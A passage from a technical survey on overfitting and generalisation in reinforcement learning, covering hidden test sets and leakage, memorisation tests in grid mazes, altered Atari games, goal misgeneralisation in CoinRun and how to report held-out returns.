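Most researchers can't use a hidden set. *Schema* (2026), which tests agents that write programs to model unfamiliar environments, uses only the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games because the organisers don't release the others for general academic use. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) is also limited to the public games. Two of the models it tests came out after the games became public, so their training data may include material about them. The experimenters removed the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but a model could still recognise a game by how it looks or behaves, so they treat near-perfect scores as evidence about the public set only. Outsiders also can't fill gaps in the official results. When Astra's score appeared, Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that its rival Fable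 5 had no published score to compare it with.

Outsiders can't inspect hidden games for mistakes, and the tester may not be neutral. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies whose models it tests. It says that donations don't influence testing or scoring, and in ARC Prize (2025) it announced plans for an independent academic panel. It also publishes its testing code and the results on public tasks, so others can check the procedure, but they still have to trust the scores on hidden games. Even the well-documented Procgen competition raised doubts. On its forum, Linasklim, in *How were generalization scores calculated*, found it suspicious that scores with 200 training levels were so close to those with unlimited levels, and for some teams higher. The organisers explained the procedure in reply. In the final results that Mohanty and colleagues published, every team scored lower with 200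 levels.

If secret test environments leak, later scores are no longer comparable with earlier ones. Each test of a commercial model sends the hidden tasks to the company that runs it, so ARC Prize keeps a second, more closely guarded set for its competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the 2025 contest, calls that year's private set "theoretically free from leakage". ARC Prize has compared commercial models on the semi-private games over six months, which is some evidence that a secret test can outlast a single competition. Even without a leak, a benchmark can stop being useful when scores approach the maximum. Astra's 99.9% leaves almost no room to measure improvement with the Provider Adapter.

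With repeated submissions, a designer can learn something about the hidden test from every score. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good versions of an agent, and their scores vary by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 20 scores will be about 5.6 points too high on average, even though the team has learned nothing about the test environments. Testing the chosen version on a second hidden set removes this bias.

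The Sonic contest did this with its 11 new levels, but the four hidden games in the Procgen competition's final had already counted towards scores in the previous round. In 2025 ARC Prize used semi-private tasks for its live leaderboard and scored the final entries once, on the fully private set. Teams had to publish their code before receiving their final scores, so they couldn't use the scores to revise it.

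A later AIcrowd contest, in which language models played games such as StarCraft II and Super Mario, also added hidden test cases for the final. According to *Final Results & Winner Announcement*, final scores were typically lower than those on the live leaderboard, and the organisers disqualified entries with hard-coded answers to the hidden tests. The lower scores could reflect tuning to the leaderboard or harder test cases. The disqualifications are clearer evidence that some entrants will tune to a hidden test if they can work out its contents.

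## Which tests detect memorisation

Machado and colleagues recommend sticky actions as a defence against memorisation, while advocates of held-out levels doubt that any test inside the training environment is enough. Checking such a test requires another way to tell which policies have memorised. Ordinary Atari games don't provide one, but in an environment with a level generator, experimenters can identify these policies using held-out levels. They can then add noise to the training levels and see whether this test identifies the same policies. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues made this comparison in the grid mazes mentioned earlier.

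### The maze experiments

Each maze contains five objects. Two give a reward of 1, two cost 1, and the last gives 0.1 and ends the episode, so a perfect episode earns 2.1. Walking into a wall costs 0.01, and an agent that hasn't finished after 200 steps loses 1. There are three types of maze:

- *Basic* is an empty room of 9 by 9 squares.
- *Blocks* is 13 by 13, with eight single-square obstacles in random places.
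- *Tunnel* is also 13 by 13, with internal walls that form long corridors.

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on a separate pool. Their learning algorithm, A3C, runs several copies of the agent in parallel, called workers, which all update one shared network. They added a test worker that played only held-out levels. It kept fetching the latest network but sent no updates back, so they could plot a test curve throughout training without the agent learning from the test levels. For each setting they ran 20 training runs and reported the few with the highest training returns, so the held-out scores played no part in the selection.

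The best agents reached the maximum training return in every type of maze, however many levels they trained on. Held-out returns rose with the number of training levels and were lower in the harder mazes. A few agents with small training sets also got worse on held-out levels as training went on.

The table gives held-out returns in Basic mazes for three kinds of network. The training return was 2.1 in all twelve cases.

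| Training levels | Fully connected | Convolutional | Large convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The convolutional networks probably did better because they apply the same small filters across the whole image, so what they learn about an object in one corner also applies elsewhere in the image. That suits a game in which an object's value doesn't depend on where it is.

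### Randomised rewards

To find out how much these networks could memorise, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues varied the probability *p* of each reward flip in the training mazes described earlier. They rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum return at 2.1 and left the held-out levels unchanged.

At *p* = 0.5, an agent can only achieve a high training return through memorisation. It doesn't observe its rewards, so it can't work out the objects' values during an episode, although it can still learn to navigate.

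The table gives the training return, then the held-out return, for ordinary convolutional agents in Basic mazes.

| Training levels | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.8 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / 0.3 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.2 / 0.5 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

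At *p* = 0.2, the usual rule still holds for most objects. With 1,000 levels, the agents learned the exceptions too, and scored 2.0 in training but only 1.1 on normal mazes. With 10,000 levels, they scored 1.6 in training and 1.5 on normal mazes, which suggests that they could no longer store all the exceptions and mostly followed the rule.

This experiment measures an agent's capacity to memorise. It can't establish whether a given policy has memorised its levels, because it trains a new policy on altered rewards. Capacity is also a poor guide to what a network does when there is a rule to learn. The large convolutional network memorised the most, with a training return of 1.6 on 10,000 fully randomised mazes, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary convolutional network and 1.3 for the fully connected network. Yet it also generalised best after training on 100 normal mazes.

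Zhang, Ballas and Pineau adapted the experiment to continuous control, where there are no separate objects to relabel. They divided a variable such as the angle of a pole into three ranges, and in some of these they multiplied the reward by a random number between −1 and 1, fixed for each level. Agents learned the random rewards when trained on one level but not when trained on 100, where they learned the true reward instead, provided enough of it remained. One of the tasks, Cartpole, is a weak test of memorisation because the agent has to keep a pole upright, and any positive reward, even a random one, encourages it to do so for longer. A policy that has learned the random reward may therefore also do well on the real task.

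### Noise that memorisers survive

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues then retested agents that had trained without noise, using the same training levels but adding sticky actions, random starting positions or both. In Basic mazes, agents trained on only ten levels still earned high returns under all three conditions, although they failed on new levels. Agents that had memorised 1,000 mazes with random rewards also earned high returns under all three conditions.

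Their main version of sticky actions was milder than the one described earlier. It repeats the action the agent *chose* on the previous step, so no action arrives more than one step late. Even a repeat probability of 0.99 lowered returns only slightly. They also tried the harsher rule, which repeats the action the environment last *executed*. At 0.99 the agent stands still for almost the whole episode, and returns fell below zero. But returns fell about as far for agents trained on 10,000 levels as for agents trained on ten, so the harsher noise didn't help to identify which agents had memorised their training levels.

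Brute fails under sticky actions because it replays a memorised sequence of actions without using observations, whereas the maze agents memorised how to act in levels they recognised. If a repeated action leaves such an agent a square or so off its usual route, it observes its new position and carries on. It has probably been there before, because A3C agents vary their routes during training by choosing actions partly at random. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues call this a "soft" lookup table.

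They also followed individual agents through mazes picked as illustrations. One agent, trained on ten Tunnel mazes, stayed in its starting corner of a new maze until time ran out. In one of its training mazes, with sticky actions, it collected both good objects and finished, losing only a few hundredths of a point for bumping into walls. But when it started from a different position in that maze, it spent the whole episode trapped in a corner. Random starts did expose this memoriser, presumably because a new start in a maze of corridors can put the agent far from any route it has learned.

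An agent trained on 10,000 mazes escaped from the position that had trapped the memoriser, but it left one of the good objects behind. With sticky actions in the same maze, it lost a point when a repeated action pushed it onto a bad object. In those two runs, the memoriser scored higher than the agent that had learned to navigate. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues expect such accidents to affect all agents about equally, so averaging over many episodes should still allow a fair comparison.

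Random starts failed to detect memorisation in an agent trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards. The agent had seen enough layouts to learn to navigate mazes, but it had also memorised which objects were good in each one. When it started from a new position in a training maze, it walked to the right objects. The values it had memorised were still correct because they didn't depend on where it started. Any test that disturbs the agent but leaves the level intact has the same limitation, because a policy that still recognises the level can use what it has memorised about it.

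Researchers still test policies from new starting positions, as *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions. The experimenters ran a pretrained policy 100 times in each level to find the rooms it could reach. They then placed the policy fine-tuned by reinforcement learning at ten random positions in each of those rooms and counted how often it succeeded at the first attempt. This is a good test of whether a policy depends on its usual route, but it can't show how the policy would do in a new level.

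### Noise during training

Cobbe and colleagues found that noise greatly reduced overfitting in CoinRun, which may seem to contradict the maze results. They trained agents on 500 levels. In one experiment, the environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. In the other, they raised PPO's *entropy bonus*, a term in its training objective that encourages more random choices. Both methods raised the held-out score by a similar amount, and by more than the four regularisation techniques described earlier. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the agents with added noise trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as most of the others. Cobbe and colleagues also had little success combining noise with the other techniques, and didn't know why.

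The two sets of results are compatible because one concerns whether noise can prevent memorisation and the other whether it can detect it. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues added noise during training, where it could change what the policy learned. They could tell that this had worked only by testing on held-out levels. In the mazes, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues added noise when testing policies that had already finished training.

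"A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also tests two ways of adding noise during training, random starts and sticky actions. Each improved held-out returns a little, but the agents could still memorise Basic mazes with random rewards almost perfectly. Using both made memorisation harder in Blocks mazes and made no significant difference in Tunnel mazes. Training with sticky actions may well produce a better policy, but finding out whether that policy has memorised its training levels still requires testing it on new ones.

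### The same gap in other environments

Atari agents usually play a game's levels in a fixed order. To imitate this, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels in each Procgen game. Each episode began on the first level, continued to the next whenever the agent succeeded, and ended when it failed. In the test, the levels came in a random order.

Most agents became competent at the first several levels, which gave what Cobbe and colleagues call an "illusion of meaningful progress". Tests on random sequences of levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. The agents rarely got past the twentieth level in training, so each saw only about 20 levels, and saw the early ones far more often than the later ones. The result shows that a training curve can rise steadily under Atari-like conditions while the agent learns very little that carries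 over to new levels, though it doesn't prove that Atari agents memorise to the same extent.

In continuous control, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau varied the number of training levels and tested agents on 100 other levels. Each level's seed determined features such as the starting state and the position of the goal. In Cartpole, agents that observed four numbers describing the cart and pole didn't overfit at all, while agents that observed the screen clearly did. A simulated arm that threw a ball into a box generalised after training on five levels, but when there were five boxes and only one was correct, it still overfitted after training on 100 levels. In another task, the agent uncovered a hidden picture through a small moving window and had to name it. Even after training on 10,000 pictures, there was still a gap between training and test performance.

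They also added random noise to what the throwing arm observed. The returns below are averages over the 100 test levels, and returns closer to zero are better.

| Training levels | No noise | Noise variance 0.2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −99.1 | −114.8 | 15.7 |
| 2 | −74.4 | −100.0 | 25.6 |
| 5 | −52.3 | −106.3 | 54.0 |
| 10 | −52.7 | −103.0 | 50.3 |
| 100 | −49.8 | −93.7 | 43.9 |

The agent trained on a single level was by far the worst on new levels, and it lost the least performance under noise because it was already performing so poorly. Measuring overfitting by the loss under noise would therefore make this agent look the most robust.

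*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests policies under altered physics. PPO agents were trained for 30 million steps on a single level of a MuJoCo task. Their training returns were stable, but they scored consistently lower on levels with a different mass, friction or gravity. Some of those levels may be harder, but the experimenters raised the test scores by adjusting the training reward according to how well policies did on a set of validation levels, so at least part of the shortfall was avoidable.

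### Editing the state of a game

If there is no generator, researchers can sometimes change a situation within the game by hand. Witty and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies in *off-policy states*, which a policy wouldn't reach by following its own choices. They changed the underlying state of the game without distorting the agent's view of it, and they didn't search for the most damaging changes, as an adversarial attack would. They found that trained networks still made poor decisions in states only slightly different from the ones they normally reached.

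The standard Atari software makes such tests difficult because researchers can't freely rearrange a game and then resume it. For *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rewrote Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that an experimenter can pause a game, edit its state and continue. They used these versions to test specific claims about what agents had learned.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Tosch and colleagues launched the ball at 72 different angles, most of which a PPO agent had probably never encountered at the start of a game. The agent handled most of them, although its scores varied a lot. No player could score when the ball moved horizontally, because it never reached the bricks or the paddle. With a vertical launch, the agent sometimes hit the ball straight up and down without making progress.

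Tosch and colleagues also tested the popular claim that Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can bounce around behind them. They removed all but one brick from a column, leaving a tunnel almost finished, and repeated this for every brick on the board. An agent that understood tunnels should have aimed for the last brick. The agent they tested instead cleared one column near the centre quickly and took about equally long to clear most of the others. They also noticed that agents hit the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like. An agent could therefore handle unfamiliar launch angles while still playing in a fairly fixed way.

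In Amidar, a maze game, the enemies follow the same loops every time. Tosch and colleagues replaced them with enemies that turned at random, followed a simple rule or chased the player on sight. The results suggested that agents had partly memorised the original paths. A chasing enemy is also harder to avoid, so a lower score against it wouldn't be enough to show memorisation. Enemies that turn at random are a better test because they remove the familiar paths without pursuing the player.

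### What counts as fresh data

These experiments are reason to revise Whiteson and colleagues' 2011 view that fresh data from a simulator makes data overfitting a minor concern. Whether it does depends on what the simulator changes. A new episode in a familiar maze contains new steps but the same walls and objects, so a policy that has memorised the maze will do well however many episodes are run. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, likewise points out that new episodes with the same kitchen, objects and camera don't establish that a robot can generalise beyond them.

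The 2011 argument holds if every trial takes place in a new environment, which is what Whiteson and colleagues proposed. They were writing about agents that keep learning while they are scored, and their experiments used a simple method on tasks with a few variables. Deep networks that can store 1,000 arbitrary mazes came into wide use later, and with them data overfitting is a serious concern whenever the agent trains on a limited number of levels.

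### What each test can expose

The table lists the kinds of memorisation that each test can and can't expose.

| Test | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions on training levels | Replay of a fixed sequence of actions | Policies that recognise the level and respond to their position in it |
| New starting positions in training levels | Fixed sequences, and policies that know only their usual routes | Policies that can navigate the level and have memorised facts about it |
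| Edited game states | Dependence on whatever the experimenter changed, such as enemy paths | Dependence on anything left unchanged |
| Randomised rewards | How much an agent is able to memorise | Whether a given policy has memorised |
| Held-out levels from the same generator | Memorisation of individual training levels, by any method | Dependence on features that all the levels share |

A test inside the training environment can therefore detect some policies that have memorised their levels, but others may pass it. The direct evidence comes mainly from one family of small mazes and one learning algorithm, and the agents in those noise tests trained without noise. Atari researchers who follow the current guidelines use sticky actions throughout training, so their agents may learn something different.

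Researchers could test how far the maze results apply to Atari by using several Atari-like games with level generators and training agents with sticky actions on anything from one level to many thousands. They would score each policy on its training levels with every kind of noise and edit, then on held-out levels. If one of the tests on training levels reliably predicted the held-out scores, researchers could use it for games that have no generator. If none did, even a very high score in a single Atari game would not show whether the agent had memorised it.

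## What a test on similar levels can miss

A policy that does well on new levels from the training generator hasn't merely memorised its training levels, but it may still have learned something other than the task, because the new levels share every regularity the generator builds in.

Suppose the designer of the coloured corridors hangs a lamp at each junction, always on the side of the correct turn. A policy that turns towards the lamp scores 1.0 on both the training levels and the held-out levels, so its generalisation gap is zero. A policy that turns towards the goal gets the same scores, and testing on more levels built this way would not distinguish the two. If someone then hangs the lamps at random, the policy that follows the lamp makes all four turns correctly with probability 1/16, which is no better than the lookup table.

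The agent that follows the lamp succeeds on any new level the generator can make, so it hasn't memorised its training levels. It resembles Justesen and colleagues' Frogs agents, which won new generated levels but lost the human-designed ones.

### The coin that moved

The standard example comes from CoinRun, the game in which a character runs from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents with an IMPALA network on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. Cobbe and colleagues' IMPALA agents had hardly any generalisation gap after training on far fewer levels, so an ordinary held-out test would probably have shown almost nothing wrong with Langosco and Koch's agents.

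Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at a random reachable place in each test level. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy still acts capably in a new environment but gets a low return because it appears to pursue a different reward from the one it trained on. In a *capability failure*, by contrast, the policy no longer does anything sensible.

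The failure is easy to overlook from the score alone, because a randomly placed coin often lies in the agent's path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A script that only runs and jumps to the right got it in 55.5%. The 3.6-point difference may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the coin was in plain view behind the agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

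Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the coin a little less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have had some effect on their behavior.

At least three goals fit the training levels equally well: reach the coin, reach the wall behind it, or keep moving right. To tell the last two apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. However, PPO's critic, the part that predicts future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those values. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although both trained on the same levels.

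They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares helped more, even though the added incentive to seek the coin was small. If a policy that ignores the coin misses about 45% of moved coins, as Armstrong and colleagues' script did, moving the coin in 2% of levels lowers its return by only about 1%. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study that replicated the failure, found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins placed anywhere.

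Agents needed more varied training in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. Those trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

Agents can also learn to pursue a step towards the real goal instead of the goal itself. In another maze game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

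Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for whether a failed policy is still pursuing a goal. It compares two explanations of a path τ through the environment:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The test compares two explanations of a policy's behaviour. One is an agent pursuing some reward function *R*, and the other is a "device" *d* following a fixed rule without any goal. The probabilities of the behaviour under these explanations are p_agt and p_dev, each computed with weights η that give the prior probability of each reward or rule. If the return is low but p_agt is larger than p_dev on average, the policy has misgeneralised its goal. The paper tests this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. A path to the goal's old position was goal-directed with probability 0.9999, while the probability was 0.07 for a path from a policy that knew a single route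 and otherwise moved at random. The paper acknowledges that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun the evidence for a wrong goal comes from watching what the agent does.

### Irrelevant parts of the image

A test on held-out levels can expose a misleading cue if the cue means something different in each level. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found a misleading cue in the *Sonic the Hedgehog* benchmark. The agent earns reward for moving right, and the timer in the corner of the screen also advances as the agent progresses. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the policy highlighted the timer and background objects such as clouds.

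Song and colleagues then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard. It still reached a return of 5,000 on the training levels, the point at which they stopped training the ordinary agents. Training agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard raised the mean return on the 11 held-out levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for the three-layer network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so these improvements are real but modest.

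They call this *observational overfitting*: the policy depends on features of the observation that have no bearing on how the environment works. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the difficulty in terms of fit, in that many policies may fit the observed data while few match the underlying mechanism. To study it in isolation, Song and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only what the agent observes. In a level θ with underlying state *s*, the observation is

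φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)),

where *f* produces features that mean the same in every level, such as the positions of enemies, *g_θ* produces features that change with the level, such as the background, and *h* combines them.

A linear version shows why a training level may not favour the right features. Let the agent observe W_c s and W_θ s, two copies of the state scrambled by different matrices. W_c is the same in every level and W_θ is not. If the best action is P s, then for any number α the policy

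a = α P W_cᵀ (W_c s) + (1 − α) P W_θᵀ (W_θ s)

chooses it, because each transposed matrix undoes its own scrambling and the two terms add up to P s. On a single training level, every α therefore earns the same return. On a new level the second matrix is different, the second term no longer unscrambles anything, and only α = 1 is safe. Song and colleagues prove that in a simplified one-step version of this task, gradient descent from a random starting point cannot remove the level-specific part, so a generalisation gap must appear.

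Deeper and wider networks reduced the gap between training and test performance in the linear task. To measure memorisation, Song and colleagues gave convolutional agents only the half of the image that was specific to each level. In one task, the three-layer network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorise two but not five, and a larger IMPALA couldn't memorise even two. Yet the larger IMPALA generalised best of the three in CoinRun. In the grid mazes of Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, by contrast, the largest network memorised the most, so a network's size alone doesn't predict how much it will memorise.

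In Song and colleagues' scheme, held-out levels reveal the misleading features because those features are always in *g_θ*. But the wall at the end of a CoinRun level belongs to *f*. It stands next to the coin in every level, including held-out ones, so the only way to find out that the policy relies on it is to change the generator.

### Atari games made easier

Most Atari games have no level generator to change, but researchers can edit a game while it runs. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) does this by overwriting values in the console's memory. In Freeway, for example, setting ten memory cells to zero turns all the cars black. The first release had 50 variations of 16 games, some easier than the original. A low score on a shifted test may only mean that the test levels are harder, and easier variations help with this usual problem.

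In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the paddle's position. In the "lazy enemy" variation, the opponent stays still after hitting the ball until the agent returns it. The ball behaves as before, but the paddle's position no longer indicates the ball's height.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents used six algorithms that learn from the screen: DQN, its variants C51, MDQN and i-DQN, and PPO and IMPALA. (IMPALA is the name of both a learning algorithm and the network introduced with it.) They had trained on the original games for 200 million frames with sticky actions. The table gives scores in the original game and in the variation for three of the algorithms and seven of the changes.

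| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders: shields three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
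| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies don't move | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Sticky actions during training evidently don't prevent this kind of failure. In Freeway, DQN never got the chicken across the road, even though the cars were stationary. But a change that makes one algorithm fail can leave another's performance intact. IMPALA still averaged above expert human scores across all the variations.

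Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a processed version of the screen showing the game's objects. Colour changes had little effect on these agents, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores sharply. One kind, which chooses actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% in nine of 15 games.

For comparison, about 130 people recruited online each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. Average scores were higher on the variation in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. On the same 15 variations, IMPALA lost more than half its score in ten games, and the other screen-based algorithms did worse. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons.

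The study's design exaggerates the contrast between people and agents. Blüml and colleagues picked those 15 variations because most agents did worse on them and they expected that people would not, so the results can't show how often agents fail when a game gets easier. People also played the variation last, when they had the most practice, and could keep learning as they played, while the agents' policies were frozen.

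In the 2024 experiment, Delfosse and colleagues also trained new PPO agents in each variation as a control. These agents trained for only 10 million frames, and the human scores are averages over as few as three people.

| Game and change | PPO in original | Same PPO in variation | PPO trained in variation | People, original → variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
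| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Boxing: one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

PPO can learn the Pong variation well, so the drop to −12.6 must come from what the agent learned in the original game, though the agent still played about as well as the people did. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even the agents trained in the variation scored zero. Punching enemies earns points in Kangaroo, so removing the enemies also removes that reward along with the danger. This makes the game easier for someone who already knows that the aim is to reach the top, but not for an algorithm that has to discover this from the score.

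### Overfitting or an ambiguous task

It's fair to object that the CoinRun agents didn't overfit. In every training level, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end were the same thing. The designer intended the coin to be the goal, but nothing in training distinguished the two, so we can hardly fault the policy for missing the intended one.

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about shape or colour, and the training mazes don't show which. Langosco and colleagues accept that their CoinRun and maze tasks are underspecified in this way. They write that failure is then unavoidable unless the learning algorithm happens to favour the intended goal. Whiteson and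 colleagues' distinction also supports the objection, because running right is overfitting only if the target distribution includes levels with the coin somewhere else.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show that training may still produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal even when a few levels distinguish it from the true one. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the true one. Suppose a fraction α of the training levels distinguish the goals, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its mean return is within α of the best possible. Training that stops within α of the optimum can therefore end with this policy.

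The same bound applies to the policy's expected return on held-out levels from that generator. If α is 0.001, a test on 1,000 new levels will contain one distinguishing level on average, and a single failure there would look like chance. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and in CoinRun, PPO did respond to an incentive of about 1%.

The usual answer to the objection is that the failure matters to the user whatever it is called. Someone who wanted coins doesn't get them, and Langosco and colleagues argue that a policy that capably pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. This is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but the cause still matters because it determines the remedy. More levels from the same generator reduce memorisation but don't resolve ambiguity about the goal. CoinRun agents needed different levels, and a small number of them helped considerably.

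The missing information can also come from a person. Armstrong and colleagues' proprietary method, ACE, used unlabelled images from 50 levels with moved coins to generate two possible rewards. After a person chose one, the agent trained on an estimate of that reward and got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 65.4% when it pursued the average of the two without this choice. The test was no longer zero-shot, because the agent trained in levels with moved coins, and it covered only one game.

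To separate overfitting from ambiguity, an experimenter can build a policy that uses only the suspected cue and measure its return. If this policy matches the best policy on both the training levels and new levels from the same generator, the task is ambiguous, as in CoinRun. If it does well on the training levels but fails on new ones, relying on the cue is ordinary overfitting. Song and colleagues' scoreboard-only agent is half of such a test. If the cue-only policy does clearly worse than the best policy even in training, an agent that follows the cue has passed up available reward, so the fault lies with the learning algorithm. The maze agents that kept heading for the corner after the cheese had begun to move may be an example of this.

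To test whether watching the ball helps in Pong, researchers could train an agent that can't see it. If this agent scored close to the usual 18 points by watching the opponent's paddle, then watching the ball would add little in the original game. A much lower score would mean that watching the ball does help, and that the ordinary agents came to depend on the paddle anyway.

All these tests require someone to suspect the right cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose instead to search for levels where the policy's return falls furthest below the best possible return, and to train on those. In their grid worlds, agents trained this way still misgeneralised sometimes, but less often than agents trained on randomly drawn levels. This works only if the generator can produce levels that expose the problem and the reward is correct in those levels. CoinRun's standard generator never moves the coin,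 so searching its levels would not have exposed the problem there.

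## Which numbers to report, and how to choose settings without using the test

Papers on generalisation usually report the mean return on held-out levels, and many add the generalisation gap, which is the training return minus the held-out return. The same policies can rank in opposite orders on these two measures.

Suppose a policy that acts at random scores 3 on both the training levels and the held-out levels. Policy X scores 8 in training and 5 on held-out levels, a gap of 3. Policy Y scores 4 and 3, a gap of 1. Ranking by the gap would put Y first, even though Y does no better than random play on the held-out levels, which means nothing it learned in training carried over. X still beats random play there by 2 points.

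### The case for each measure

Kirk and colleagues give the best argument for reporting the gap between training and held-out return. In supervised learning, the test examples usually resemble the ones a system will meet in use, so the test score is what matters. Reinforcement learning benchmarks are often very unlike the eventual task, and scores on them vary a lot with tuning. A researcher may therefore care less about the score than about how far performance falls on new levels. If algorithm A has a higher held-out return but a much larger gap than algorithm B, someone with a new problem might choose B, because its performance in use should stay closer to what they saw in training.

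They also give two arguments against using the gap. A random policy is likely to have a gap of zero, and the size of the gap means little if training and test rewards aren't comparable, as with Packer and colleagues' heavier robots.

They recommend comparing algorithms first by held-out return, on benchmarks that each pose a specific kind of problem. The gap is then an additional measure that can break ties between algorithms with similar held-out returns, or inform users who need a predictable policy more than a high average.

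This seems right, but the case for choosing B depends on an algorithm's gap in one environment predicting its gap in another, and the Procgen results described below give little reason to expect that. Reporting both training and test returns also loses nothing, because readers can calculate the gap from them, but they can't tell from the gap alone whether the policy is any good.

In Pan's cellular automaton benchmark, the gap between training and held-out success can't separate DQN from DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains in that model. DQN succeeded in 7.3% of episodes under the training rules and 4.8% under the held-out ones, while DreamerV3 succeeded in 6.2% and 3.6%. Pan gives both the same drop, 2.6 percentage points, but DQN solved a third more held-out episodes than DreamerV3, and the 95% intervals for held-out success don't overlap.

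A small gap can also hide a different failure. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) examined methods that generate their own training levels as the agent learns. The agents did badly on both the original training levels and the test levels, so their gaps were small, but they tended to do well on the kind of level their own method had generated. The study proposes an additional measure, the *over-generalisation gap*, to detect this failure.

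### Measuring what random play scores

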